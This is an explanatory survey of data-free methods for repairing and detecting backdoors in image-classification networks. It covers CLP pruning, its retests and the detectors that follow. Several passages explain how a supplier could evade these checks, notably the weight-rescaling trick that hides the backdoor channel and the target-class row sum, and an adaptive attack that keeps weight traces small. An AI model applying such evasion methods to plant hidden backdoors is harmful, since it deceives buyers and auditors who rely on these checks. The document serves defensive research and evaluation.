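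The input-aware attack is the exception. Its ASR after pruning is about 14 times the floor on CIFAR-10 and about 45 times on Tiny ImageNet, and it accounts for half of the average remaining ASR on the first dataset and two thirds on the second. CLP brings ASR below 2% for WaNet and the sample-specific attack, which Zheng and colleagues also class as varying their triggers. This counts against the idea that recognising a trigger that changes with every picture takes more channels than CLP's threshold can catch. Zheng and colleagues do not explain the difference.

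ASR also doesn't measure whether triggered pictures that no longer land in the target class are classified correctly, and some may end up in another wrong class. Zheng and colleagues report only ASR and clean accuracy, so their experiments show that the attacker loses control of the output but not that the network recovers the right answer.

CLP's advantage over the other methods is mostly in its worst cases. Its ASR never exceeds 9.88% on CIFAR-10 or Tiny ImageNet, although it has the lowest ASR for only three of the seven attacks on CIFAR-10. On that dataset, fine-tuning leaves the clean-label attack with an ASR of 0.39%, compared with 2.84% for CLP, but leaves the Trojan attack at 99.99%. ANP's highest ASR on CIFAR-10 is 86.22%. NAD's never exceeds 10.61% on CIFAR-10, but it leaves the Trojan attack at 95.05% on Tiny ImageNet. For a buyer who doesn't know which attack to expect, a method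 without large failures is more useful than one that does slightly better against a particular attack.

### Errors in the published tables

At least one of the figures published by Zheng and colleagues must be wrong. The same figures appear in their preprint and in the version published at ECCV, a computer vision conference.

On CIFAR-10, NAD and ANP have the same clean accuracy and ASR, to two decimal places, for single-target BadNets, the input-aware attack and WaNet. Two different repair methods are unlikely to match this closely by chance, so somebody probably copied one method's numbers into the other's column. NAD's printed average ASRs are also wrong. Its seven ASRs on CIFAR-10 average 3.67%, but the printed average is 4.30%. On Tiny ImageNet they average 45.57%, but the printed average is 62.13%, and 45.57 appears in the row below as the size of the drop. According to the text, fine-pruning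 has the best result against the clean-label attack, but its remaining ASR in the CIFAR-10 table is 93.21%.

This doesn't affect the averages in CLP's own columns, which are correct, but it weakens the comparison with NAD on CIFAR-10, where CLP's lead shrinks to less than one percentage point. Zheng and colleagues report one figure for each case and don't show how results vary over repeated training runs, and a lead that small could easily be noise. When Tajalli and colleagues trained WaNet networks on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds, the ASR before any repair ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%.

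The other oddity is in a separate table, which reports CLP's results for five attacks on CIFAR-10 with 1%, 5% and 10% of the training data poisoned. The stated default is 10%, so the 10% row should match the main results. Instead, the 1% row matches them in 17 of its 20 cells.

The most likely explanation is that the table's 1% and 10% labels are swapped. According to the text, CLP does worst on the clean-label attack at 1% poisoning, leaving an ASR of about 10%, but the table has that figure, 10.04%, in the row marked 10%. The networks in that row also have higher clean accuracy and weaker backdoors before pruning, as expected with less poison. For example, the blended attack has an ASR of 83.63% in that row and 100% in the row marked 1%. If the labels are correct, the main CIFAR-10 experiments used a tenth of the poison that Zheng and colleagues reported.

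With the labels swapped, the clean-label attack's success rate (ASR) after CLP is 2.84% at 10% poisoning, 5.96% at 5% and 10.04% at 1%. For single-target BadNets, the rates are 1.38%, 6.42% and 2.76%, with no clear trend. Batch normalisation can enlarge the norms of channels that respond to rare features, which suggests that CLP should remove rarer triggers more easily. These results don't support that, although the remaining ASR is a crude test and the results don't cover poisoning rates below 1%.

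### The threshold, other architectures and running time

Zheng and colleagues give no rule for choosing CLP's threshold $u$, which they set to 3 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on Tiny ImageNet.

Zheng and colleagues varied $u$ from 10 down to 0 for five of the CIFAR-10 attacks. As $u$ falls and CLP deletes more channels, ASR collapses before clean accuracy starts to fall. The values of $u$ between these two points are the settings that work. For the blended attack, results change little between $u = 3$ and $u = 5$. The clean-label attack has the narrowest working range, which they think may be because its channels' norms stand out less.

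Near $u = 0$ the network breaks down, and for some attacks ASR climbs back to 100%. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the deletion of nearly all the channels, but pruning at $u = 0$ removes only those above the layer's mean. Losing something like half of every layer is still enough to make a network's predictions meaningless. An ASR of 100% at that point needn't mean that the backdoor has returned, because a network that puts every picture in the target class, with or without a trigger, has the same ASR.

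The order in which the two curves fall suggests a way to choose $u$ without knowing the trigger, which is to lower $u$ until accuracy on clean pictures starts to drop. This would need some clean test data, so the method would no longer be data-free, and the narrow interval for the clean-label attack would leave little room for error.

To see whether CLP depends on the architecture, Zheng and colleagues planted BadNets backdoors in six networks trained on CIFAR-10: VGG-11, VGG-16, ResNet-18, ResNet-34, SENet-18 and SENet-34. They report good results on all six and recommend a $u$ of 3 to 4 in general, but the best value for VGG-16 is about 9, which doesn't work on the others. A channel in a layer of 64 can be at most $\sqrt{63} \approx 7.9$ standard deviations above the mean, so at $u = 9$ CLP deletes nothing from VGG-16's first two layers, which have 64 channels each. The channels it removed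 to disable that backdoor were therefore in the later, wider layers.

All six are convolutional networks, and this comparison used only BadNets. The evidence for the harder attacks comes from ResNet-18 alone.

CLP took 2.87 seconds on a CPU. The other methods ran on a GPU and took between 12.35 seconds (fine-tuning) and 25.68 seconds (NAD). Zheng and colleagues call CLP almost five times faster than the next fastest method. The ratio is actually 4.3, although CLP ran on slower hardware. At 2.87 seconds each, an auditor could process about 30,000 such networks a day on one machine.

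### Removal is not a verdict

The pruning results are stronger evidence than the scatter plots because deleting channels is an intervention. UCLC and TAC could be correlated even if the channels had no effect on the output. But when CLP deletes a set of channels, ASR falls from 100% to 1.38%, so at least some of those channels must have been carrying the backdoor's effect. Clean accuracy falls only slightly, which shows that the deleted channels mattered much less for classifying clean inputs.

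Zheng and colleagues don't report a control that deletes the same number of channels at random from each layer, so they don't directly test whether deleting almost any channels would have destroyed the backdoors. Their fine-pruning results give a little evidence against this, because at least two backdoors can survive a good deal of pruning. Fine-pruning chooses which channels to delete by a different rule and then trains the network further, yet on CIFAR-10 the Trojan attack still succeeds 86.43% of the time and all-to-all BadNets 66.82% of the time.

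The result applies to the deleted channels as a group. Zheng and colleagues don't report how many channels CLP deleted from each network, or what fraction of them responded to the trigger. ASR and clean accuracy could look the same as in the table if CLP removed ten channels and only two of them carried the backdoor. The fall in ASR also doesn't confirm the Lipschitz argument in particular, since any rule that deleted the same large filters would have produced the same fall.

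The experiments also do not test CLP as a detector. A detector has to tell backdoored networks from clean ones, and all 14 networks in the main experiments had a backdoor. Detection would require a decision rule, such as flagging any network that loses more than a certain number of channels, and a measurement of how often the rule flags clean networks. Zheng and colleagues propose no such rule and report no false-alarm rate. They present CLP as a removal method, and Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) classify it as mitigation, not model detection, in their overview of 17 defences in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*.

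Tajalli and colleagues supply part of the missing comparison by also measuring UCLC in clean networks. For each ResNet-18, they report the highest value in any layer. On CIFAR-10, this is 6.09 for the clean network, 6.59 for BadNets at 5% poisoning and 5.76 for the blended attack at 0.3%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, it is 4.92 for the clean network but 4.64 for the BadNets network, whose backdoor works every time. Across their four datasets, 61 backdoored networks have an ASR of at least 60%, and 12 of these have a lower value than the clean network trained on the same data.

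An auditor who looked only for a high maximum UCLC would therefore miss some working backdoors, unless the threshold were low enough to flag clean networks too. CLP might do better because it compares each channel with the rest of its layer, and a channel can be an outlier in its layer without having the highest score in the network. The figures include only one clean network per dataset, so they don't measure how much UCLC varies between clean networks.

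## Independent tests and attackers who adapt to the method

Zheng and colleagues reported average ASRs below 3% after CLP on both their datasets. Three other groups have since run CLP on networks they backdoored themselves. CLP removed many of these backdoors too, but it missed some completely, and it often reduced clean accuracy more than in the original experiments.

### One threshold for every network

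Dunnett and colleagues ran the widest test, comparing 16 repair methods against eight attacks. They used CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. On each dataset they trained four architectures (a ResNet-18 variant, VGG-19, EfficientNet-B3 and MobileNetV3-Large) with poisoning ratios of 1%, 5% and 10%. This gave 288 combinations of attack, dataset, architecture and poisoning ratio.

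CLP has been tested with the BackdoorBench toolkit. Researchers had been testing defences in settings too different for a fair comparison, so *BackdoorBench* (2024) offers a shared code base with 20 attacks and 32 defences.

CLP performed about as well as fine-pruning, which dates from 2018. None of the newer pruning methods had a better median result than fine-pruning. That is a respectable result for CLP, because it had no clean pictures, while fine-pruning had between 2 and 100 per class. CLP's median ASR was low, but the backdoor survived in a long tail of networks. Its loss of clean accuracy also varied much more than fine-pruning's.

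Some of this variation probably comes from the threshold $u$. Dunnett and colleagues set it to 3 for every network, although the best value had varied between networks in the original experiments. A fixed value is still a realistic test, because a buyer without data can't tune the threshold.

CLP's typical accuracy loss rose sharply on EfficientNet, where ASR also varied widely. One possible reason is that EfficientNet relies on depthwise convolutions, in which each filter reads a single input channel. CLP compares filter norms within a layer, assuming that every filter receives the same input. In a depthwise layer the inputs differ, so a filter's norm may be large only because its input signal is weak. Dunnett and colleagues do not test this explanation, and they report no similar jump for MobileNet, which also uses depthwise convolutions.

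They did measure whether triggered pictures return to their correct class after the repair, which the original experiments left out. If a network was 90% accurate before the repair and classifies 60% of triggered pictures correctly afterwards, they count a shortfall of one third. Most methods left large shortfalls, and even the two that were best at lowering ASR did so in some settings. For most methods the shortfall grew as the classification task became harder, but CLP's did not.

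### Three results for the same backdoor

Zheng and colleagues tested CLP on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Against a BadNets attack with a 3-by-3-pixel patch, CLP left an ASR of 1.38% and lowered accuracy by 0.40 percentage points. Two other groups tested CLP with the same architecture, dataset, attack and patch size. In *Clean and Compact*, Phan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) reported an ASR of 3.29% after CLP and an accuracy loss of 5.68 points. Xu and colleagues reported an ASR of 49.02% after CLP and an accuracy loss of 4.14 points.

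Five attacks appear in all three sets of results. On these five, CLP reduced clean accuracy by an average of 0.66 points in the original experiments, 4.64 points in Phan and colleagues' experiments, and 2.86 points in Xu and colleagues' experiments.

Neither later paper explains the difference. Xu and colleagues used the code released by CLP's inventors, with its default settings, so a faulty reimplementation is unlikely to be the cause. One later paper proposed a rival defence and the other a new attack, so both groups had little reason to tune CLP. The difference may also come from how the networks were trained, because the training recipe affects how filters are scaled.

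CLP, however, did better against the input-aware attack in independent tests than in the original experiments. The attack had the highest remaining ASR in the original experiments, 9.88% on CIFAR-10, but Phan and colleagues got 1.27% and Xu and colleagues 0.74%. Triggers that change with every picture therefore don't seem to be a general weakness of CLP on this dataset.

CLP's largest accuracy loss is on CIFAR-100, where Phan and colleagues tested it on four backdoored networks. Average ASR fell from 79.29% to 2.29%, but average clean accuracy also fell, from 70.05% to 51.37%. On GTSRB, clean accuracy fell by only 0.63 points, and an average ASR of 8.08% remained. A buyer with no data could not detect a 19-point drop in accuracy after a repair.

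### Stealthy triggers, visible weights

Many newer attacks are designed to hide the trigger from people viewing the images or from tests of the network's internal activations. Xu and colleagues examined whether such attacks also leave few traces in the weights. They ran 12 attacks against 17 defences, nine of which change the suspect network's weights.

They first measured TAC for 512 channels of each network. The backdoored networks had channels with far higher TAC than the clean network. They then deleted the channels whose TAC exceeded a cutoff. For each of ten attacks, some cutoff removed the backdoor while keeping clean accuracy high. The attacks hid their triggers in the pictures or the activations but still depended on a few prominent channels.

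On CIFAR-10, each of the 12 attacks also failed against at least one of the nine weight-changing defences. Xu and colleagues count an attack as failed if its ASR drops below 60%. This threshold favours the defences, because a backdoor that works half the time is still a serious problem.

The table gives their results for CLP. Each cell shows the ASR after pruning, in per cent, followed in brackets by the loss of clean accuracy in percentage points. Before pruning, every ASR was above 90% except for SSDT on GTSRB (77.78%) and Narcissus on ImageNet200 (81.28%). The CIFAR-10 and GTSRB networks are ResNet-18s. ImageNet200 contains 200 ImageNet classes, with pictures 224 pixels wide instead of 32, and its network is InceptionNeXt-Small, a more recent convolutional design.

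| Attack | Main feature | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | ImageNet200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Small patch | 49.02 (4.14) | 0.47 (0.81) | 64.86 (9.91) |
| Blended | Faint pattern over the picture | 0.54 (4.12) | 0.00 (2.71) | 23.38 (0.68) |
| WaNet | Slight warp | 2.12 (2.07) | 18.14 (8.55) | 99.78 (4.06) |
| Input-aware | New trigger for each picture | 0.74 (0.64) | 14.63 (1.00) | 84.49 (2.77) |
| AdvDoor | Noise computed to mislead a network | 6.13 (4.75) | 66.39 (5.71) | 100.00 (2.82) |
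| Bpp | Reduced colour depth | 1.89 (0.82) | 2.29 (1.53) | 2.34 (1.26) |
| Clean-label | Labels left unchanged | 0.38 (3.35) | not tested | not tested |
| Narcissus | Labels unchanged, trigger uses target-class features | 97.82 (0.39) | 97.60 (1.61) | 86.37 (0.74) |
| Adap-Blend | Some triggered pictures keep correct labels | 99.62 (0.25) | not tested | not tested |
| SSDT | Affects only chosen classes | 1.20 (0.04) | 19.31 (1.37) | 94.00 (gain of 0.57) |
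| DFST | Training discourages simple trigger features | 3.53 (2.80) | not tested | not tested |
| DFBA | Attacker edits the weights directly | 9.57 (0.03) | not tested | not tested |

On CIFAR-10, CLP brought the success rates of nine of the 12 attacks below 10%. One of them is DFBA, in which a supplier writes the backdoor into the finished weights by changing a single neuron in every layer except the last. CLP's threshold suits DFBA well because one channel with an extreme norm stands out more than several such channels would.

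CLP barely weakened the Narcissus and Adap-Blend backdoors. The Narcissus trigger exploits features that the network already uses to recognise the target class, so the backdoor may not need an unusually strong channel. Both attacks work by poisoning the training data, so CLP can fail even when whoever trained the network was honest.

Clean accuracy does not show whether the repair worked. CLP lowered it by 0.04 points on the SSDT network and removed the backdoor. On the Adap-Blend network, CLP lowered it by 0.25 points without usefully weakening the backdoor. On the BadNets network, CLP lowered it by more than 4 points, and the trigger still worked about half the time.

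### Larger pictures and a newer network

CLP did far worse on ImageNet200, which has larger images than CIFAR-10. Six of the eight attacks kept an ASR above 60%, and the average across all eight was 69%, compared with 20% on CIFAR-10. WaNet's ASR was 2.12% on CIFAR-10 and 99.78% on ImageNet200.

The dataset and the architecture changed together, so it's unclear from these results which of them caused the trouble. InceptionNeXt's depthwise convolutions, which EfficientNet also uses, may be part of the cause. The backdoors were not impossible to remove, since I-BAU, a defence that fine-tunes the network on 1% of the training data, brought seven of the eight below 60% on the same dataset and architecture. CLP's good record comes mostly from ResNet-18 and small pictures, and a buyer with a modern network trained on full-size photographs shouldn't expect the same success.

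### Whether the channels separate

Dunnett and colleagues object to the idea behind CLP because, in the original plots of UCLC against TAC, most filters respond at least a little to the trigger. The filters do not form distinct clusters for backdoor and normal behavior, so pruning may not be the best strategy.

Most filters can be expected to respond somewhat to a white square, because it changes the pixels and even a clean network's filters would react to it. Pruning can work without two clusters if a few channels carry enough of the backdoor. Xu and colleagues' experiment with deleting channels by TAC suggests that this was true for ten attacks. Where CLP fails against attacks of this kind, it probably prunes the wrong channels. Ranking channels by TAC would have identified the right ones, but the auditor can't compute TAC.

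The objection is stronger when the attacker plans for the defence. Xu and colleagues also built an attack that limits its traces in the weights. After CLP, the attack's ASR was still 87% to 88% on CIFAR-10, 93% on GTSRB and 94% on ImageNet200. The attack also resisted most of the other defences.

For this attack, even deleting channels by TAC reduced clean accuracy, which suggests that the backdoor uses channels that the network also needs for clean inputs. A more accurate score than CLP's would not solve this problem. CLP also finds no channels to remove if a backdoor is spread over many channels with ordinary norms, and lowering $u$ would mostly remove channels that the network needs.

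The attack requires control over training, so a supplier could use it, but someone who only poisons data could not, at least in the form Xu and colleagues tried. When they tried to limit the traces with poisoned pictures alone, CLP cut the ASR of their most effective version from 90.78% to 5.84%. This result is also much weaker than the proofs that some backdoors can escape every efficient test, because it concerns a fixed list of defences.

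### Other ways to use large weights

FT-SAM, a defence published in 2023, gives some independent support to CLP's premise. According to Dunnett and colleagues, its developers found that weight norms correlate positively with TAC and that ordinary fine-tuning hardly changes those norms. FT-SAM trains the network on clean pictures while disturbing its weights, large ones more than small ones. Because the network has to become accurate despite the disturbance, training tends to shrink the unusually large weights.

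In the CIFAR-10 tests by Xu and colleagues, none of the 12 existing attacks had an ASR above 24% after FT-SAM. It reduced Narcissus to 23.98% and Adap-Blend to 22.40%, although CLP had no effect on either. A method that adjusts all the weights a little can work with only a loose correlation between norm and TAC, even when no channel is extreme enough for CLP to delete. But FT-SAM also learned from 500 clean pictures, so the norms alone can't explain its results. Dunnett and colleagues found that FT-SAM reduces accuracy considerably more when clean pictures are scarce.

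Phan and colleagues tried to improve on CLP without using real data. Their method, Clean and Compact, splits each layer's weights into components, measures each component's strength by its singular value, and scales down any component whose standardised value exceeds 4. This resembles CLP's cutoff, but a component can span many filters, and the method weakens it instead of deleting it. The method can then drop weak components to make the network smaller. Finally, it generates 5,120 synthetic pictures, partly from the averages stored in the batch-normalisation layers, and fine-tunes the network on them. Because it runs the network on these pictures, it is not a weights-only method.

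Clean and Compact's main advantage over CLP is higher clean accuracy. Over six single-target attacks on CIFAR-10, it averaged 91.82% accuracy against CLP's 89.33%, with nearly equal average ASRs of 2.18% and 2.35%. On CIFAR-100, it kept 67.06% accuracy where CLP kept 51.37%. CLP has the lower ASR in five of the ten cases in the paper's main CIFAR-10 table, although Phan and colleagues write that their ASR is consistently lower than CLP's.

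Much of the method's effect comes from the fine-tuning. Phan and colleagues report results for the scaling step alone on four of the attacks. Its average accuracy was about one point higher than CLP's, but its average ASR was 7.42%, against 2.66% for CLP. An auditor who may not run the network cannot fine-tune it, and without fine-tuning, CLP was more effective against these backdoors.

Two other parts of the comparison deserve little weight. In one test, Phan and colleagues made CLP delete half of the network's parameters, and accuracy fell to between 10% and 14%. CLP isn't a compression method, and at its usual threshold it could never delete that many. Their table for other architectures gives identical CLP results for ResNet-34 and MobileNetV2 under one attack, and for ResNet-34 and VGG-19 under another. These duplicates look like a copying error.

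Clean and Compact kept attack success rates below 5% for four attacks when the attackers knew how it worked. However, Phan and colleagues designed those attackers themselves, and Xu and colleagues did not include the method among their 17 defences.

### CLP as a first step

CLP takes only seconds and needs no data, so it could still be worth running before slower methods even though it misses some backdoors.

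The order of the steps matters, though, because Phan and colleagues got worse results when they applied their synthetic-picture fine-tuning after CLP than with CLP alone. On the BadNets network, accuracy fell from 88.45% to 80.27% and ASR rose from 3.29% to 5.18%. They suspect that CLP damages the batch-normalisation layers that the synthetic pictures depend on. An auditor who wants to try other repairs should start from a saved copy of the original network.

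Running CLP on a network with no backdoor may do little harm, at least on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues describe two networks in which an attempted backdoor failed, with ASRs below 1.5% before any repair. CLP lowered accuracy by 0.11 points in one and 0.70 in the other. Two small networks are weak evidence, and the losses on CIFAR-100 and EfficientNet suggest that accuracy could fall much further elsewhere.

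The three later evaluations don't test CLP as a detector either. Counting the channels above the threshold would probably miss networks like those backdoored with Narcissus and Adap-Blend, where pruning changed little. An unusual number of outliers would be a reason to look further, but a network without outliers would need the slower tests just as much, especially if its supplier might have known about CLP.

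## Outlier tests on the final layer and probes with synthetic inputs

CLP compares channels and does not determine whether a network has a backdoor. Other methods compare classes, which can reveal both whether there is a backdoor and which class it sends inputs to.

### A test on row sums

An image classifier usually ends in a matrix with one row per class. The earlier layers turn the image into a list of features $z$, and the score of class $i$ is $W_i z + b_i$, where $W_i$ is row $i$ and $b_i$ is an offset. The network chooses the class with the highest score.

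Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, argue that a backdoor leaves a mark on the target class's row. For one picture, a training step changes row $i$ by

$$\Delta W_i = \eta\,(y_i - \hat y_i)\,z^{\top},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $y_i$ is 1 if the picture's label is $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat y_i$ is the probability that the network gives to class $i$. The bracket is positive only for the class on the picture's label. Each row therefore adds up the features of pictures with its own label and subtracts some of the features of all the others.

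In a poisoned training set, pictures with the trigger have the target class's label, whatever class they came from. A picture of a cat with the trigger still has most of its cat features, so the target's row in the final layer's weight matrix gains weight on cat features, and likewise on the features of the other classes. If features are never negative, as after a ReLU, these gains all raise the row's sum.

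The brackets for any one picture add up to zero over the classes, because the labels and the probabilities each sum to 1. The other rows together therefore lose whatever the target's row gains, apart from the effect of weight decay. Fields and colleagues saw this in two backdoored speech networks, where the target's average weight was higher than in a clean network and the other classes' averages were lower.

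To find such a row, they use Dixon's Q-test, a test from 1950 for a single outlier in a small sample. They average the weights in each row, but sums give the same result because every row has the same length. If $S$ is a row's sum, then

$$Q = \frac{S_{\text{largest}} - S_{\text{second largest}}}{S_{\text{largest}} - S_{\text{smallest}}}.$$

Suppose a network with ten classes has nine row sums spread from 1.0 to 2.0 and one of 5.0. The gap between the two largest sums is 3.0 and the range is 4.0, so $Q = 0.75$. Published tables list the threshold that $Q$ would rarely exceed if all the sums came from one Gaussian distribution. Fields and colleagues quote 0.468 for eight classes at 90% confidence. The threshold for ten classes is lower, since a gap that fills so much of the range is rarer in a larger sample. Since 0.75 is well above the threshold, the class with the sum of 5.0 is the suspected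 target.

### From 100% detection to 58%

The largest test in the 2021 paper used 174 backdoored and 502 clean networks from the TrojAI programme. With a cutoff of 0.38, the Q-test missed 2% of the networks whose trigger was a small coloured polygon and flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. Fields and colleagues chose this cutoff using the same networks, so these error rates are somewhat optimistic.

The paper reports inconsistent results for the other type of trigger, an Instagram-style filter over the whole picture. The text gives a 2% miss rate with 9% false alarms, but the table beside it gives a 16.3% miss rate at the same false-alarm rate. In the table, reducing the miss rate to 4.7% raises false alarms to 44.6%. The introduction claims 98% detection with under 4% false alarms on the whole collection, but this seems to be true only of the polygon triggers.

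The claim of 100% detection on common datasets rests mainly on a test that perfectly separated 40 backdoored networks from 20 clean ones, all trained on the German traffic sign dataset GTSRB. The target class stood out whether it had 210 training images or 2,250, so class size alone does not explain the signature. The test also detected the Trojan attack in two face-recognition and two speech networks. It missed the same attack in an age classifier because the target class's row of weights had an unusually low average to begin with.

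The Q-test did much worse in later experiments. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, ran it on 1,350 backdoored and 232 clean networks with a wider range of attacks. It caught 57.8% of the backdoored networks and flagged 15.5% of the clean ones. They were promoting a rival detector, and they counted a detection only if the method also identified the right target class. But they tuned the Q-test's cutoff separately for each dataset and architecture, which should have helped it.

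### Where the assumptions fail

The Q-test is designed to detect a single outlier. If a second class in the example also had a row sum of 5.0, the gap, and therefore $Q$, would be zero. An all-to-all backdoor, which sends each class to a different one, gives no row an advantage over the rest. The test also needs more than a few classes. With two, the gap is the whole range, so $Q$ is 1 for every network, clean or backdoored.

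The assumption of non-negative features also affects detection, but it does not explain every failure. Yu, Yin and colleagues used patch triggers to train 72 backdoored networks for each of several architectures. The Q-test detected all 72 GoogLeNets but none of the PreactResNet18s, whose final features can be negative. It also detected only 19 of the VGG-16s, although their features are non-negative.

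The derivation also assumes that the final layer is trained on poisoned images. In another experiment, the attacker supplied only a backdoored feature extractor, and an honest user trained the layers after it on clean images. The Q-test detected 3 of these 120 networks. The signature is also weaker when fewer training images are poisoned. Across three sizes of ResNet, the test detected 90% of backdoors when 10% of the training images were poisoned and 67% when 1% were.

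Fields and colleagues tried to evade their own test with an attack that penalises the gap between the target class's average weight and the overall average during training. The attack hid the outlier, but clean accuracy fell from 97.6% to 95.8% and attack success rate from 99.1% to 98.3%. It also left a cluster of small negative weights in the target's row that is easy to see in a plot.

A supplier can do this more easily with the rescaling that defeats CLP. Suppose the target's sum of 5.0 in the example is made up of 4.0 on one feature, which has zero weight for the other nine classes, and 1.0 on the rest. The supplier multiplies that feature by 8 in the layer before and divides the target's weight on it by 8. The target's sum falls to $0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5$, in the middle of the other classes' sums, and the network gives exactly the same output for every picture.

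### Recovering a trigger from noise

The remaining methods run the network. The detector of Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks*, starts from a picture of random noise $x$ and searches for a patch that excites the network's last internal layer. It changes the picture to

$$\hat x = (1 - m)\cdot x + m \cdot \delta,$$

where the mask $m$ determines which pixels change and $\delta$ holds their new values. The search maximises

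$$\sum_i w_i\, r_i(\hat x) - \lambda \|m\|_1,$$

where $r_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and the last term penalises large masks. The weights $w_i$ are non-negative and sum to 1. The search adjusts them too, which lets it concentrate on the neurons that respond most.

After 5,000 steps, the detector measures how much each class's score has risen, averaged over many noise pictures. A very large rise for one class indicates a backdoor, because a backdoored network should have a shortcut from the trigger to the target class. In the published examples from backdoored networks, the recovered patch often resembles the trigger's shape, though its colour and position may differ. In clean networks, the patch looks like noise.

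Wang and colleagues tested the method on ten backdoored and ten clean networks and reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.99. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored network scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. With 100 possible pairs, an AUC of 0.99 means that about one pair was in the wrong order. AUC was 0.92 for clean-label attacks. It fell to 0.70 when the attacker poisoned only 0.5% of the training pictures, but those backdoors worked only 30% of the time.

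The method has performed poorly in other researchers' tests. In a 2023 comparison, it caught 11% of the backdoored networks, with a 5% false alarm rate. Yu, Yin and colleagues found that it flagged 9.1% of clean networks but only 7.3% of backdoored ones, which is worse than flagging networks at random. Architecture may partly explain these results. In the 2023 comparison, the method caught 76% of ResNet-50s with a patch trigger that worked on every class, but no VGG-16s.

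### Shuffling channels

Like CLP, the method in *Randomized Channel Shuffling* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) relies on triggers being concentrated in a few channels. The paper argues that clean images activate many channels, so clean and triggered inputs should react differently when the channels are shuffled.

The method randomly reorders the input channels of the filters in the last few convolutional layers, so each filter receives the wrong inputs. It then measures how far each image's features move from their original values, and how much this distance varies within each class. Repeating this with more layers shuffled gives a curve for each class. A class whose curve is far from the median curve is the suspected target.

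The pictures come from the suspect network's own training set, sorted by label. Cai and colleagues correctly say that the method needs no clean data, but it still needs this training set. The target class behaves oddly because some of the pictures with its label contain the trigger. A company that trained its own network on scraped pictures could use the method, but a buyer who has only the model file couldn't.

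They trained 25 clean and 25 backdoored networks for each of seven combinations of attack, dataset and architecture, and correctly classified 165 of the 175 clean networks and 165 of the 175 backdoored ones. They again used the cutoffs that maximised accuracy on the tested networks. All the backdoors had the same target class, and for BadNets and WaNet the attacker poisoned 10% of the training pictures.

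The method can also detect backdoors with more than one target class. On CIFAR-10, AUC stayed above 0.9 with up to four target classes out of ten, then fell to 0.77 with five, when the target classes were no longer a minority. AUC was 0.945 for backdoors that affect only some source classes.

### FreeEagle

*FREEEAGLE* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) focuses mainly on backdoors that affect only some classes. For example, a trigger might make the model classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign but have no effect on other signs. The Q-test's argument is weaker for these backdoors because it depends on the target's row gathering features from every class.

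FreeEagle cuts the network near the middle and works only with the later part.

1. For each class, it starts from random numbers at the cut and adjusts them until the later layers confidently choose that class. It does this twice and averages the results.
2. It runs the averaged numbers through the later layers and records the probability of every other class.
3. It averages the probability that each class receives from the others. If $v$ is the list of these averages, the score is

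$$M = \frac{\max(v) - Q_3}{Q_3 - Q_1},$$

where $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ are the first and third quartiles of $v$.

The reasoning is that the later layers must let trigger features override the source class's ordinary features. This slightly raises the target class's probability even without a trigger.

Even in clean networks, "cat" receives a high probability from "dog" because the classes are similar. A weak backdoor to another class adds a second high value, which can lower the score $M$. In the published CIFAR-10 examples, a clean network scores 0.962 and two backdoored ones score 3.681 and 0.397. FreeEagle therefore flags networks that score unusually far above or below a typical clean score, which it sets at 1.0 for colour pictures.

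Fu and colleagues trained thousands of networks on four datasets. With a cutoff tuned for each setting, FreeEagle caught 73% to 100% of backdoors that affected every class and 70% to 89% of those that affected one source class, with at most 5% false alarms. The triggers in these tests were patches, blended patterns and colour filters. When the trigger was a natural feature, a green meadow behind a sheep, FreeEagle caught 62%.

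An auditor doesn't know the attack in advance, so can't choose a cutoff to match it. With one cutoff for all the networks, FreeEagle caught 65% of the backdoored ones, with a false alarm rate of 4%. That detection rate is well below the rates for individual settings, but FreeEagle still did better than the five other detectors in the comparison, four of which used real images. Yu, Yin and colleagues later measured a detection rate of 35.0% and a false alarm rate of 12.5% for FreeEagle.

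FreeEagle also does worse with fewer classes, because quartiles computed from only a few values are a poor basis for identifying outliers. For a blended trigger that affects every class, it detected 99% of backdoored networks with 43 classes but 73% of those trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten.

### Random vectors in the final layers

The newest of these methods is HTell, which Yu, Yin and colleagues published in May 2026. It feeds random numbers directly into the network's head, the layers that turn features into class scores, instead of searching for a trigger. It then averages the probability that each class receives. If one class's average exceeds a cutoff, HTell flags the network and reports that class as the target. In one test with ten classes, where an even split would give each class 0.10, the cutoff was 0.179.

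When the head is a single matrix, HTell is closely related to the Q-test. For architectures with non-negative features, it draws each feature uniformly between 0 and 1. A feature's average value is then one half, and the average score of class $i$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[W_i z + b_i] = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j W_{ij} + b_i .$$

When every feature is 0.5, a class's score is half its row sum plus its offset. In the example with row sums of 5.0 for the target and 1.0 to 2.0 for the other classes, if the offsets are zero, the target's score is 2.5 and the other scores are between 0.5 and 1.0. The target then receives about 39% of the probability.

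For architectures whose features can be negative, HTell draws its probes from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero. A row's sum then has no effect on its average score, but rows with larger norms give more widely spread scores, so the probes detect those rows. This may explain why HTell works on PreactResNet18, where the Q-test fails. Gaussian probes caught 98.1% of the backdoors in that architecture, while uniform probes caught 57.1%.

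HTell detected 99.0% of 4,850 backdoored networks and wrongly flagged nine of 426 clean ones, or 2.1%. None of these networks had been used for tuning. They covered four datasets and included a vision transformer. For backdoors that don't favour a single class, a variant of HTell compares the head's responses with the average response of known clean networks. It detected 693 of 700 all-to-all backdoors with a false-alarm rate of 3.8%, and 86 of 88 clean-label backdoors with a rate of 10%.

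HTell inspects a network without any pictures, but the researchers chose its settings using 85 clean and 485 backdoored networks that they had trained on real data. An auditor would have to repeat some of that work for a new architecture. Ranking may help an auditor who has a collection of similar networks but doesn't know which are clean. In mixed collections of networks with the same architecture and dataset, HTell's scores ranked most of the backdoored networks at the top, with no need for a cutoff.

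### Access and false alarms

The table compares the five methods. The last two columns give the share of backdoored networks caught and the share of clean networks wrongly flagged.

| Method | Needs besides the weights | What it assumes about the backdoor | Developers' figures | Retest in 2026 |
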